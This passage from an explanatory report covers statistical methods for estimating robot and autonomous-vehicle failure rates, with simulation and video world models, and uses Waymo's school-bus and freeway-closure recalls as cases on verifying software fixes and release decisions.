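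Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a policy that succeeds in all 20 of its trials could have a true success rate of only 83%. Distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 trials of each, or about 28 hours at the speed above.

### Adding back the simulator's average error

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it for predictions from machine-learning models, and in robotics the simulated trials serve as the predictions. The laboratory runs *n* trials twice, once on the real arm and once in simulation with the same object in the same place. It then runs *k* more trials in simulation only. The estimate of the real success rate is

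*S* + (*R* − *M*)

where *S* is the success rate in the extra simulated trials, *R* the rate in the real trials and *M* the rate in their simulated counterparts. The term in brackets is the simulator's average error, with the sign reversed.

Suppose the arm succeeds in 42 of 60 real trials (70%). The simulated arm succeeds in 45 of the 60 matched trials (75%) and in 78% of 2,000 extra simulated trials. The estimated real success rate is 78 + (70 − 75), or 73%.

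If a simulator is always five points too optimistic, the correction removes those five points. The gain depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated outcomes in matched trials. With the counts above, the two outcomes differ in about 7 of the 60 trials when ρ is 0.7, and in about 17 when ρ is 0.3.

When the correlation is low, the correction can add more noise than the extra simulations remove. At 0.3, the estimate in the example would be uncertain by more than 13 points in either direction, compared with 11.6 points for the 60 real trials alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the simulator a weight *w*:

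*R* + *w* × (*S* − *M*)

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance at the best weight for a closely related method. For a success rate *p*, it gives a 95% interval of roughly

± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* × (1 − ρ² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)))

The table applies this formula to 60 real and 2,000 extra simulated trials, with a success rate of 70%.

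| Correlation | 95% interval | Real trials needed without simulation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | ±11.6 points | 60 | 0 |
| 0.3 | ±11.1 points | 66 | 6 |
| 0.7 | ±8.4 points | 115 | 55 |
| 0.9 | ±5.4 points | 281 | 221 |

Running more simulations soon helps very little. At a correlation of 0.7, 200 extra simulated trials give an interval of ±9.2 points, 2,000 give ±8.4, and an unlimited number would give ±8.3. To narrow the interval much further, the laboratory needs a more accurate simulator or more real trials.

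The formula also assumes that the matched trials and the extra ones come from the same range of conditions. If staff choose easy objects for the real trials, the correction may be wrong for other objects.

### Savings in practice

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a photograph and placed it in a simulated copy of the workspace. The first policy they tested had been trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. Each of the 60 "trials" was the average score for one object over five real runs, for 300 runs in total.

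The correlation was 0.70. With 700 extra simulated objects, the 90% interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 points, which saved just over 25% of the real trials. The formula above predicts a saving of about 45%, but Badithela and colleagues used more cautious intervals that are valid for any number of trials. For a general-purpose policy called π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%.

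The extra objects came from a different collection than the real ones, which may have distorted the result. In simulation, π0 scored 82% on the matched objects but only 77% on the extra ones. These averages would give a corrected estimate of about 78%, whereas the real arm averaged 82.5%. The gap may be due to chance, but if the extra objects were harder, the correction cannot remove that difference.

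The correlation between simulated and real results varies widely between uses. Luo and colleagues compared real drives through intersections with simulated reconstructions of them, measuring how close the car came to another vehicle. The correlation was above 0.9, and 138 real drives with 781 extra simulated ones gave as narrow an interval as 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs saved no real trials. Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 real trials, so the variance fell by only 6%.

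*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. The researchers tested one policy in three sets of 20 real trials. Across the three sets, the standard deviation of the estimated success rate was 11.5 points using real trials alone and 2.6 points using the corrected estimates. But real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 19 of the 60 matched trials, and their correlation was about 0.3. With a correlation that low, even the best weight should reduce the standard deviation by only about 5%. Three estimates are also too few to measure a standard deviation reliably, so most of the improvement was probably luck.

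Matching each real trial with a simulated one is laborious and sometimes impossible. *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to use simulated data that have no real counterpart. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026), X4Val's guarantee holds only for large samples, which laboratories seldom have.

Chen and Weng's own method tests each possible success rate with a series of imaginary bets. To test a rate of 50%, for example, a gambler bets against it before every real trial, using a set of simulators to decide how much to stake. The method rules out 50% if the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the true rate is 50%. Poor simulators make the gambler win more slowly but don't invalidate the result, and the laboratory can stop whenever the interval of remaining rates is narrow enough.

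In tests that included a wheeled robot arm, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods with a guarantee. With 30 or fewer real trials, they were 32% narrower. These averages exclude Badithela and colleagues' method. In most of the tests, the "simulators" were generic probability distributions, not models of the robot, so much of the gain must have come from better betting rather than better simulation.

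### Video models as test environments

Recreating a scene in a conventional simulator takes a lot of work. SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests from 2024, recreated scenes by tuning the physics and editing the images to resemble the real ones. According to Badithela and colleagues, it ranked policies in the same order as real trials. Researchers now also run closed-loop tests of policies in video world models, which need only a starting image.

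Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted the video generator Veo to simulate robot trials. The team checked the model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The model also predicted which changes to a scene would matter most. Unfamiliar objects to pick up lowered performance the most, followed by a new background, while extra toys on the table lowered it the least. Each simulated run lasted only eight seconds, and objects occasionally appeared out of nowhere.

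*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares two models on three tasks, with five real runs of each policy on each task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models often showed failed grasps as successes. On average, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would have appeared to succeed 18% of the time, which would give false confidence in the policy. However, that experiment measured true success rates in another simulator, not on a real robot.

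In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a model called HF-WM predicted the outcomes of 90 real sessions for each of six policies. It replayed the movements recorded in those sessions, so the policies never reacted to the generated images. Each prediction also required a real run first, so the experiment does not show that the model could replace real trials.

| Simulator | Ranking of policies | Absolute success rate |
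|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator of Badithela and colleagues | Not tested | 0.5 to 6 points too low on matched trials |
| Veo | Accurate | Too low |
| Models in *Persistent Robot World Models* | Newer model better than the older one | Too high in both |
| *DreamTrue* | Close to the reference simulator | Wrong by 7 points on average |
| HF-WM | Almost perfect | Correlation of 0.983 with real rates |

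A developer choosing between two versions needs only a good ranking, but an acceptance criterion is an absolute number. A simulator that halved every success rate would still rank the policies perfectly, with a correlation of 1. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that even a good ranking may not extend to a new policy, which might enter unfamiliar situations or exploit an error in the model.

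The 0.983 is also weak evidence of how many real trials HF-WM could save. It is based on averages for six policies, whereas the saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials of one policy. A simulator may correctly predict that a policy succeeds 70% of the time and still be wrong about which trials fail.

Ma and colleagues compared seven video models on eight tasks to learn what makes a model good at this job. They used 324,000 short generated clips, chained into longer runs. People judged whether each run had the same outcome as the real one and, separately, how realistic it looked. Following the robot's commands accurately over a long run mattered more than realistic images. This makes sense because a gripper that drifts by a centimetre in the video can miss a cup that the real one would have grasped.

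### When the real trials contain no dangerous failure

These results all concern frequent failures. Suppose a robot arm injures someone's hand once in 10,000 trials. There is a 99.4% chance that 60 real trials contain no injury. If the matched simulations contain none either, *R* and *M* are both zero, so the correction is zero and the corrected estimate is the simulator's own injury rate. A simulator that produces two injuries in 2,000 extra trials then gives an estimate of 0.1%, which is ten times too high, while one that cannot produce this kind of collision gives an estimate of zero.

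The calculated uncertainty is also misleading. Because every matched pair agrees, the usual formula treats the simulator's error as exactly zero. But if the true injury rate were 4%, the arm would have a 9% chance of completing 60 trials without an injury. A method that must remain valid even when the simulator is useless therefore cannot rule out a 4% rate with 95% confidence. Without any injuries in the trials, the laboratory also cannot measure the correlation between simulated and real injuries, so it has no basis for choosing how much weight to give the simulator.

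Badithela and colleagues ran into this problem with ordinary failures. When they left out the hardest starting position, π0 averaged 98.3% on the real arm, and the correlation fell to −0.05. Adding more simulations then did not narrow the interval, however many they added. The method had already stopped working when π0 was about 2% short of a perfect average, a shortfall far larger than any failure rate that a safety standard would accept.

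Even with a very good simulator, a lot of real testing would remain. Showing that injuries occur less than once in 10,000 trials takes 30,000 injury-free trials, by the rule of three. In the earlier table, a correlation of 0.9 reduced the number of real trials needed by a factor of nearly five. If the same reduction applied to injuries, the laboratory would still need more than 6,000 real trials.

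Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring something that varies every time, such as the smallest distance between the arm and a person. Luo and colleagues took this type of measurement at intersections. But their method estimates the average distance, which can stay the same while the rare trials that end in contact become more common. They describe rare, severe outcomes as a separate problem that their method does not yet cover.

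Another approach splits the dangerous failure into steps. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) does this for an arm that predicts where a person might be in the next moment and keeps out of that region. The arm can hit the person only if the prediction fails, and failed predictions are common enough to count in recordings. The researchers replay each failed prediction with the person at random positions around the arm and count how often they touch. If one prediction in 2,000 fails and one replay in 500 ends in contact, the dangerous failure rate is one in a million predictions. This estimate depends on the assumed positions and excludes dangers that don't begin with a failed prediction, such as a faulty brake.

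### Task success and freedom from harm

Many failed tasks are harmless, but a robot can complete its task and still hurt someone. The Gemini Robotics Team used Veo to look for such cases by editing hazards into images of ordinary scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand next to the block. It also closed a laptop when told to, even though scissors were still inside. Most success measures would count the closed laptop as a success. The team reproduced both cases with a real robot and props.

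This search found real defects without endangering anyone. Like the searches for driving failures, it did not measure how often the defects cause harm, because the team had selected scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction.

Ordinary success measures can also overlook how the robot did the task. Xu and colleagues note that reported success rates for grasping an object are often above 95% on standard benchmarks. When they required the robot to grasp a specified part of the object, the best policy succeeded 80% of the time. They then tested five of the policies by changing the instruction from one part to another, such as from a bottle's cap to its body, and none ever grasped the new part. Which part the robot grasps hardly matters for a bottle, but it does matter when the robot hands someone a knife.

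Some benchmarks test safety separately from task success. The Gemini Robotics Team describes ASIMOV, which builds its scenarios from real-world scenes and hospital injury reports, and ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos and questions about physical limits. Both test whether a model recognises a danger in text, images or video, but not what the robot does next. A model that correctly identifies a pan as hot may still move the pan towards someone's arm.

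Video models can test those movements, but they generate only images. A video can show a gripper touching a hand without showing whether it presses with 20 newtons or 200, so checking the limits on contact force still takes a physics simulator or a real arm pressing on a force sensor.

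## Checking that a fix has lowered the failure rate

After a machine fails dangerously, its maker changes the software and then has to check whether the change worked. This is easier than establishing a failure rate from scratch, because the engineers know what went wrong and still have the old version for comparison. But a fix can prevent a repeat of the incident that prompted it without preventing similar ones, and a month without failures after the release may be luck. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it, and they entered closed freeway lanes again less than four months after a recall over closed construction zones.

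### Old and new software in the same scenes

Engineers first reproduce the failure in simulation by rebuilding the scene from the car's recording and running the old software in it. If the simulated car does not fail, the simulator lacks something that mattered on the road, and a pass by the new software doesn't show that the fix worked. Many simulators include random elements, so the old software may fail in only 30 runs out of 100. The new software then has to fail less often than that, and a single run without a failure can't show that it does.

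Next they vary the scene. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 followed a crash in May. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped for an officer directing traffic, then moved off and hit another vehicle after crossing traffic hid the officer. If the officer was out of sight for two seconds, an engineer could prevent the crash in that exact scene by making the car wait for three. Testing a variant in which a lorry hides the officer for ten seconds would show that this fix is too narrow.

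The engineers then run both versions on the same variants. With invented results for 1,000 of them:

| | New software passes | New software fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old software passes | 890 | 10 |
| Old software fails | 90 | 10 |

Across the same 1,000 scenarios, the old software fails in 100 and the new software in 20. In 900 scenarios the two versions have the same outcome, so these don't help to show which is better. In the other 100, only the old version fails 90 times and only the new version fails 10 times. If the versions were equally good, each of those 100 results would be like a coin toss, and 90 heads in 100 tosses would almost never happen. Using identical scenarios also means that neither version can benefit from an easier set.

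The 80% drop estimates the drop on the road only if the engineers weight the scenarios by how often they occur there. The ten scenarios in which only the new software fails need a separate investigation, because the fix created those failures.

### Held-back scenarios and new failures elsewhere

Engineers who adjust software until it passes a set of scenarios may end up fitting it to that set. A careful developer therefore withholds some scenarios from them until the work is finished. Suppose the old software fails in 10% of all scenarios, while the new software fails in 1% of those the engineers used and 8% of those they never saw. The 8% is the better forecast, so the fix removed a fifth of the failures, not nine tenths.

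The held-back scenarios have to differ in kind from the others. A thousand variants of one recording share the same street and the same bus, so holding back 200 of them at random tests very little. Holding back whole towns, bus models or types of road is a better test. This matters most for learned components, because developers often retrain them on recordings of the failure, and a network can learn to handle those recordings without learning to handle other buses.

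A held-back set also becomes less reliable the more a team uses it. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%.

*Regression testing* looks for failures that a fix has caused elsewhere. Engineers run the new version on the whole scenario library, including scenes unrelated to the fix, and examine every case that used to pass and now fails. After Waymo's school-bus update, its cars no longer prioritize getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus, so an obvious scene to check is one where the car should move, such as when an ambulance approaches from behind.

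New failures are harder to catch in situations that seem unrelated to the change. The August 2025 release that caused the school-bus failures had changed how the cars predict what other road users in general will do. Waymo says in its recall filing with NHTSA that the feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles was older than that release and had not caused this behaviour before. Engineers who tested the new predictions only on ordinary traffic would have missed the effect. Even if the cars pass 10,000 unrelated scenarios without a failure, the rate of new failures in such scenarios could still be as high as about one in 3,300, by the rule of three.

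### How many failures a comparison needs

On the road nobody can run the same encounter twice, so engineers have to compare counts. Suppose a fleet had *k* failures before a fix and none afterwards, over the same amount of exposure. If the fix did nothing, each failure was as likely to fall in the second period as in the first. The chance that all of them fell in the first is

1 / 2^*k*

Suppose a system is tested for the same amount of time before and after a fix, and all the failures occur before it. If the fix had no effect, the chance of this result is one in eight with three failures, so it is weak evidence that the fix worked. The chance is one in 16 with four failures, which just misses the usual 5% limit, and one in 32 with five, which meets it.

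Passing shows that the rate fell, but not by how much. If the new failure rate is *r* times the old one, the chance becomes 1 / (1 + *r*)^*k*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest new rate consistent with the data, as a multiple of the old rate.

| Failures before, none after | Chance if the fix did nothing | Reduction shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | None |
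| 5 | 1 in 32 | At least 18% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | At least 65% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | At least 84% |
| 32 | 1 in 4 billion | At least 90% |

A company that wants to show a tenfold improvement this way needs 32 failures before the fix. Nobody should wait for 32 dangerous failures before acting, so for serious defects, most of the evidence that a fix works has to come from simulation and staged tests, or from a much longer period after the fix.

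The period after the fix is often shorter than the one before, because people want an answer quickly. If *a* is the exposure before the fix and *b* the exposure after, the chance that all *k* failures fall before a useless fix is (*a* / (*a* + *b*))^*k*. For five failures in ten weeks followed by two clean weeks, that chance is 40%. The company would need a little over eight clean weeks to pass the 5% test.

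The choice of starting point can also mislead, because companies tend to act after a bad run. Suppose a fleet has one failure a month on average, and its owner changes the software after any month with three or more, which happens by chance in 8% of months. If the change does nothing, the next month will still have one failure on average, so the rate will seem to have dropped by at least two thirds. The owner can avoid this by leaving the month that prompted the change out of the comparison.

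### School holidays and the choice of exposure

Everything so far assumes that exposure is the same before and after the fix, but whether it is depends on the unit used to measure it. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses about 1.5 times a week by 20 November 2025, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At that rate, ten weeks of term would bring about 15 violations. Suppose a company releases a useless fix on the last day before a ten-week summer holiday. Its cars would drive as many miles as before but commit no violations, because no school buses would be running.

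If exposure is measured in miles, 15 failures before the fix and none after would happen by chance only about once in 33,000 cases. If it is measured in encounters with stopped school buses, the second period has no exposure, so the result provides no evidence about the fix. If the fix did not work, the violations would resume in the first week of term.

Counting encounters can also show fairly quickly whether a fix has worked. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as referring to "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000 encounters a week with a stopped bus, the fleet needs ten school weeks without a failure to show that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 goes wrong.

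A car that does not recognise a school bus will record neither the encounter nor its own failure, so a count from the car's logs leaves out the worst cases. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, so violations can be counted without relying on Waymo's software.

Releasing the new version to part of the fleet first avoids the holiday problem, because the old and new software run in the same traffic on the same days. It also limits the damage if the new version has a serious new defect. It is less useful for measuring improvement, because few failures occur during a short release. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in steps over 12 days. At the earlier rate of 12 citations in about seven weeks, the whole fleet would have received about three in that time with the old software, and half the fleet only one or two. A slower release would give a better comparison, but it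 would leave more cars with a known defect on the road. If the defect is dangerous, it makes more sense to update every car and keep the fleet out of the situation that triggers it until there is evidence that the fix works.

### Waymo and the school buses

According to Waymo's filing, the defect came from the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The update reached the cars between 5 and 17 November.

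The Austin school district documented 19 violations in the first three months of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Atlanta count starts three months before the August release, so the defect described in the filing cannot explain any cases before the release.

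On 5 November Waymo told the Austin district in a letter that it had updated its software to solve the problem. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter, as the district's lawyer complained in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the five may have involved cars that did not have the update yet, because the release began only that day. But according to The Washington Times (2025), Austin officials pointed to at least three incidents after 17 November, by which time every car had the new software, so the gradual release does not explain all five.

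The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had solved the problem. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "respectfully declined". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo said the November update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo filed recall 25E-084, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

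Waymo's comparison with humans is plausible. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that US drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Spread over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 13 times per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would illegally pass about 26 buses in the roughly two million miles Waymo was driving each week. Austin and Atlanta together reported fewer than two Waymo violations a week. The comparison is crude, because it uses miles and because other cities may have had cases that no camera recorded. It also doesn't show whether the update worked, since cars can be better than human drivers and still have the defect that the update was supposed to remove.

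By mid-January 2026 the Austin total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Schools had been closed for about three of the eight weeks since 20 November, so the figures are an example of the holiday effect.

| Period | Violations | Per calendar week | Per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the school year to 20 November | 19 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
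| 20 November to mid-January | 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The rate per calendar week fell by more than half, and a drop that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The rate per school week fell by a third, which would occur by chance about 31% of the time. Two months after the update, the Austin count was therefore weak evidence of any improvement.

One of the January violations had a cause that an update to the car's own software might not have removed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended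 stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings, because investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. The remote assistant's answer was wrong, but the car had also needed to ask about a bus with flashing red lights in daylight and clear weather. A simulation without the remote assistant, or with one that always answered correctly, could not have reproduced this failure.

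Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on real school buses. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that the data covered various light patterns and conditions, and that its performance had materially improved since the update. Real buses are a good source of new scenarios because their lights flash in different ways. Engineers can use the recordings for training or testing, but a recording used for training can no longer serve as held-out test data.

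In the filing, Waymo's only statement about the simulated tests behind the fix is that the release followed "successful validation". It does not say how many scenarios it ran, whether the old software failed in them, or whether it held any back while developing the fix. Waymo may have made such checks, but an outsider cannot judge how strong the evidence was.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. That majority does not show that the remedy failed, because the later period was much longer. Schools were open for roughly three months of the school year before that date and about nine months between it and the query. At an unchanged rate, three quarters of the incidents would have come in the later period, or more because the fleet was growing. If the actual share after that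 date was 60%, the rate per school month halved. The update did not end the violations, but without NHTSA's counts nobody can tell how much it reduced them.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Excluding the summer holidays, that period includes about 20 weeks of school. If Austin's cameras had still been catching one violation a week, and the police had issued a citation for each, 20 weeks without one would be practically impossible, so something probably did improve after the winter. But Waymo's statement covers only citations, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it.

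### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures came in clusters. Waymo's June 2026 recall filing with NHTSA lists one car that drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger in one May incident said that the car sped up through the zone and that police chased it.

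The formula 1 / 2^*k* requires independent failures. These 13 were not independent, because they came from cars running the same software on three days. If they had been, the probability of 13 failures followed by none by chance would be 1 in 8,192. Counting each day's failures as one event raises that probability to 1 in 8, so the result does not prove that the fix worked.

Waymo halted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. On 17 June, NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) and described the remedy as still under development, although Waymo says the first cars had received new software the day before. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

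The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. Each change needs a regression test because it could introduce new failures. For example, a car that slows sharply on a freeway because of a few stray cones could cause a rear-end collision. The filing doesn't describe any simulated tests for the old failures or for new ones.

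According to AutoSpies's summary of a new recall filing, eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Another three did so on 9 November. The first listed incident came more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If there were no incidents in those months, a check at the end of September would have made the fix look successful, with 13 failures before it and none after.

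On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Its statement, reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, said that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action for the incidents in May.

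The Interstate 280 case shows why engineers need to test many variations of a failure. The June update had improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles when the cars detected a possible construction zone, but police can also hold back traffic where there are no cones or signs. A developer who counts only entries into construction zones would not count the Interstate 280 case as a repeat of the old failure, although in both cases a car entered a road that the authorities had closed. Someone should decide before the release which events will count against the fix.

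Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology as it expands to more complex environments. When Waymo filed the recalls, it was still working on a fix to keep its cars out of closed lanes.

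The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so the software encounters real closures while a person can take over. By the rule of three, handling 300 closures without an error would show that the cars mishandle fewer than one in 100. The closures would all have to be different, because a hundred cars passing the same row of cones in one night provide little more evidence than one car does.

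## Deciding on release and monitoring afterwards

By the end of testing, the maker of a self-driving taxi has results from simulations and track tests, road mileage, reliability figures for brakes and sensors, and a list of known gaps. No single one of these is enough to decide whether the taxi may carry passengers. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for release.

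### A safety case in miniature

A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it down until each part rests on evidence that somebody can check. A full one can contain hundreds of claims. This is a single branch, with invented evidence:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, the taxi stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans |
| Argument | It detects them in time and brakes hard enough, and the simulator is accurate for such stops |
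| Evidence | 100,000 simulated encounters, 300 track tests with a dummy, brake measurements |
| Doubt | Every simulated pedestrian and every dummy was adult-sized, and a van hides a child for longer |

Engineers call such a doubt a *defeater*. The maker can answer it with new evidence, such as track tests with a child-sized dummy, but more simulations with adults would not help. The maker can also narrow the claim by limiting the taxi to 15 mph beside parked vans. If neither works, the claim fails, and so does every claim that depends on it.

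Some branches of a safety case concern the company rather than the car. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes audit reports on the company's documented processes in its evidence for incident analysis, retesting and updates to the safety case. Such a report shows that the company has a procedure for retesting after a change, but not that the tests would catch a defect.

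### Waymo's approval guidelines

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most companies. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo applies to each release.

| Criterion | What Waymo's reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, functional limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the harm that could follow |
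| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other people start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and needless slowing |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations |
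| Vulnerable road users | All results that involve pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders or motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and performance in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
| Risk management | Unresolved risks above "very low", and delays in dealing with them |
| Field safety | New hazards in service, and whether to suspend it |

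At Waymo, the owner of each method writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result. The guidelines don't include the targets, so outsiders can't check how strict the targets are.

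The twelve results do not add up to a single score. Favarò and colleagues consider it currently impossible to total all the risks in purely numerical terms, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. Myers and Saigol proposed a stricter procedure where failing one prescriptive test ends the evaluation.

There is a statistical reason for some flexibility. If a good release had a 5% chance of narrowly missing each of twelve independent targets, 46% of good releases would miss at least one. But a committee that is allowed to overlook one missed target can rationalize overlooking an important one. Waymo says that single events have blocked entire deployments.

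The predicted collision rate combines road and simulated evidence most directly. Engineers calculate it from collisions and near misses in testing and earlier service, together with simulations of what would have happened otherwise, for instance if a test driver had not taken over. Suppose a new release has two collisions in two million test miles, and drivers take over 40 times to avoid a possible collision. If the simulator gives each of those 40 cases a 10% chance of ending in a collision, the prediction is six collisions, or three per million miles. If the true chance is 30%, the prediction should have been 14, or seven per million. With a human benchmark of five per million, the simulator's error would make the taxi look better than a person when it should look worse.

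Favarò and colleagues give no fixed weight to either kind of evidence. Waymo also counts data from earlier releases whose behavior is still relevant, and how much it relies on each source depends partly on how much the software has changed. In its safety case, Waymo argues that applying this whole method consistently will keep risk acceptable from one release to the next. A sound method can still let through a defective release, so the decision also has to limit the harm a mistake would cause.

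### Releasing in stages

When Waymo's board approves a release, it can attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog from the operational design domain, capping the fleet's mileage, dividing the miles between cities, or installing the software on a few cars first. A company can introduce an industrial controller even more cautiously by having it only recommend settings at first, as Google did with its cooling system.

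The cap limits harm because expected harm is the risk per mile multiplied by the miles driven. Suppose a maker predicts 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, but the true rate is ten times that. In ten days, the fleet of 1,000 taxis would drive two million miles and have about 14 injury crashes, compared with 0.7 for a fleet of 50.

The same small exposure means that injuries cannot serve as the warning signal. The maker needs a more frequent event, such as a near miss, and a threshold for pausing that it sets before the first taxi leaves the depot. In this example, the maker predicts one near miss every 20,000 miles:

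| Ten-day stage | Miles | Near misses expected | Pause at | Chance of a needless pause | Chance of a pause if the true rate is double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 taxis | 100,000 | 5 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 200 taxis | 400,000 | 20 | 29 | 3% | 97% |

The first stage would miss a doubled rate nearly half the time but catch a tripled rate 93% of the time. The second stage can detect smaller increases because it has more data. Unless the threshold is set in advance, managers who see 12 near misses instead of five can dismiss the increase as an unusual week.

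A staged release can reveal a problem only if the cars meet the conditions that cause it and somebody is counting that kind of failure. Waymo gradually installed the software release that led to its school-bus recall, but most of the fleet had it before the first violation that Waymo identified, so the gradual installation did not prevent the problem from spreading.

### What regulators demand

Authorities differ mainly in whether they examine the car before release or act on its record afterwards.

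| System | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | An authority assesses the manufacturer's evidence and the vehicle | The manufacturer reports data from service to the authority |
| UN Regulation 185 | An authority audits the company and reviews its safety case | The manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports safety-relevant events |
| US federal law | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
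| California | The state issues permits for a stated operational design domain | The state can restrict or suspend the permits |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises the vehicle, and licenses the operator if there is no driver | Inspectors can investigate incidents, and the government can suspend authorisation |

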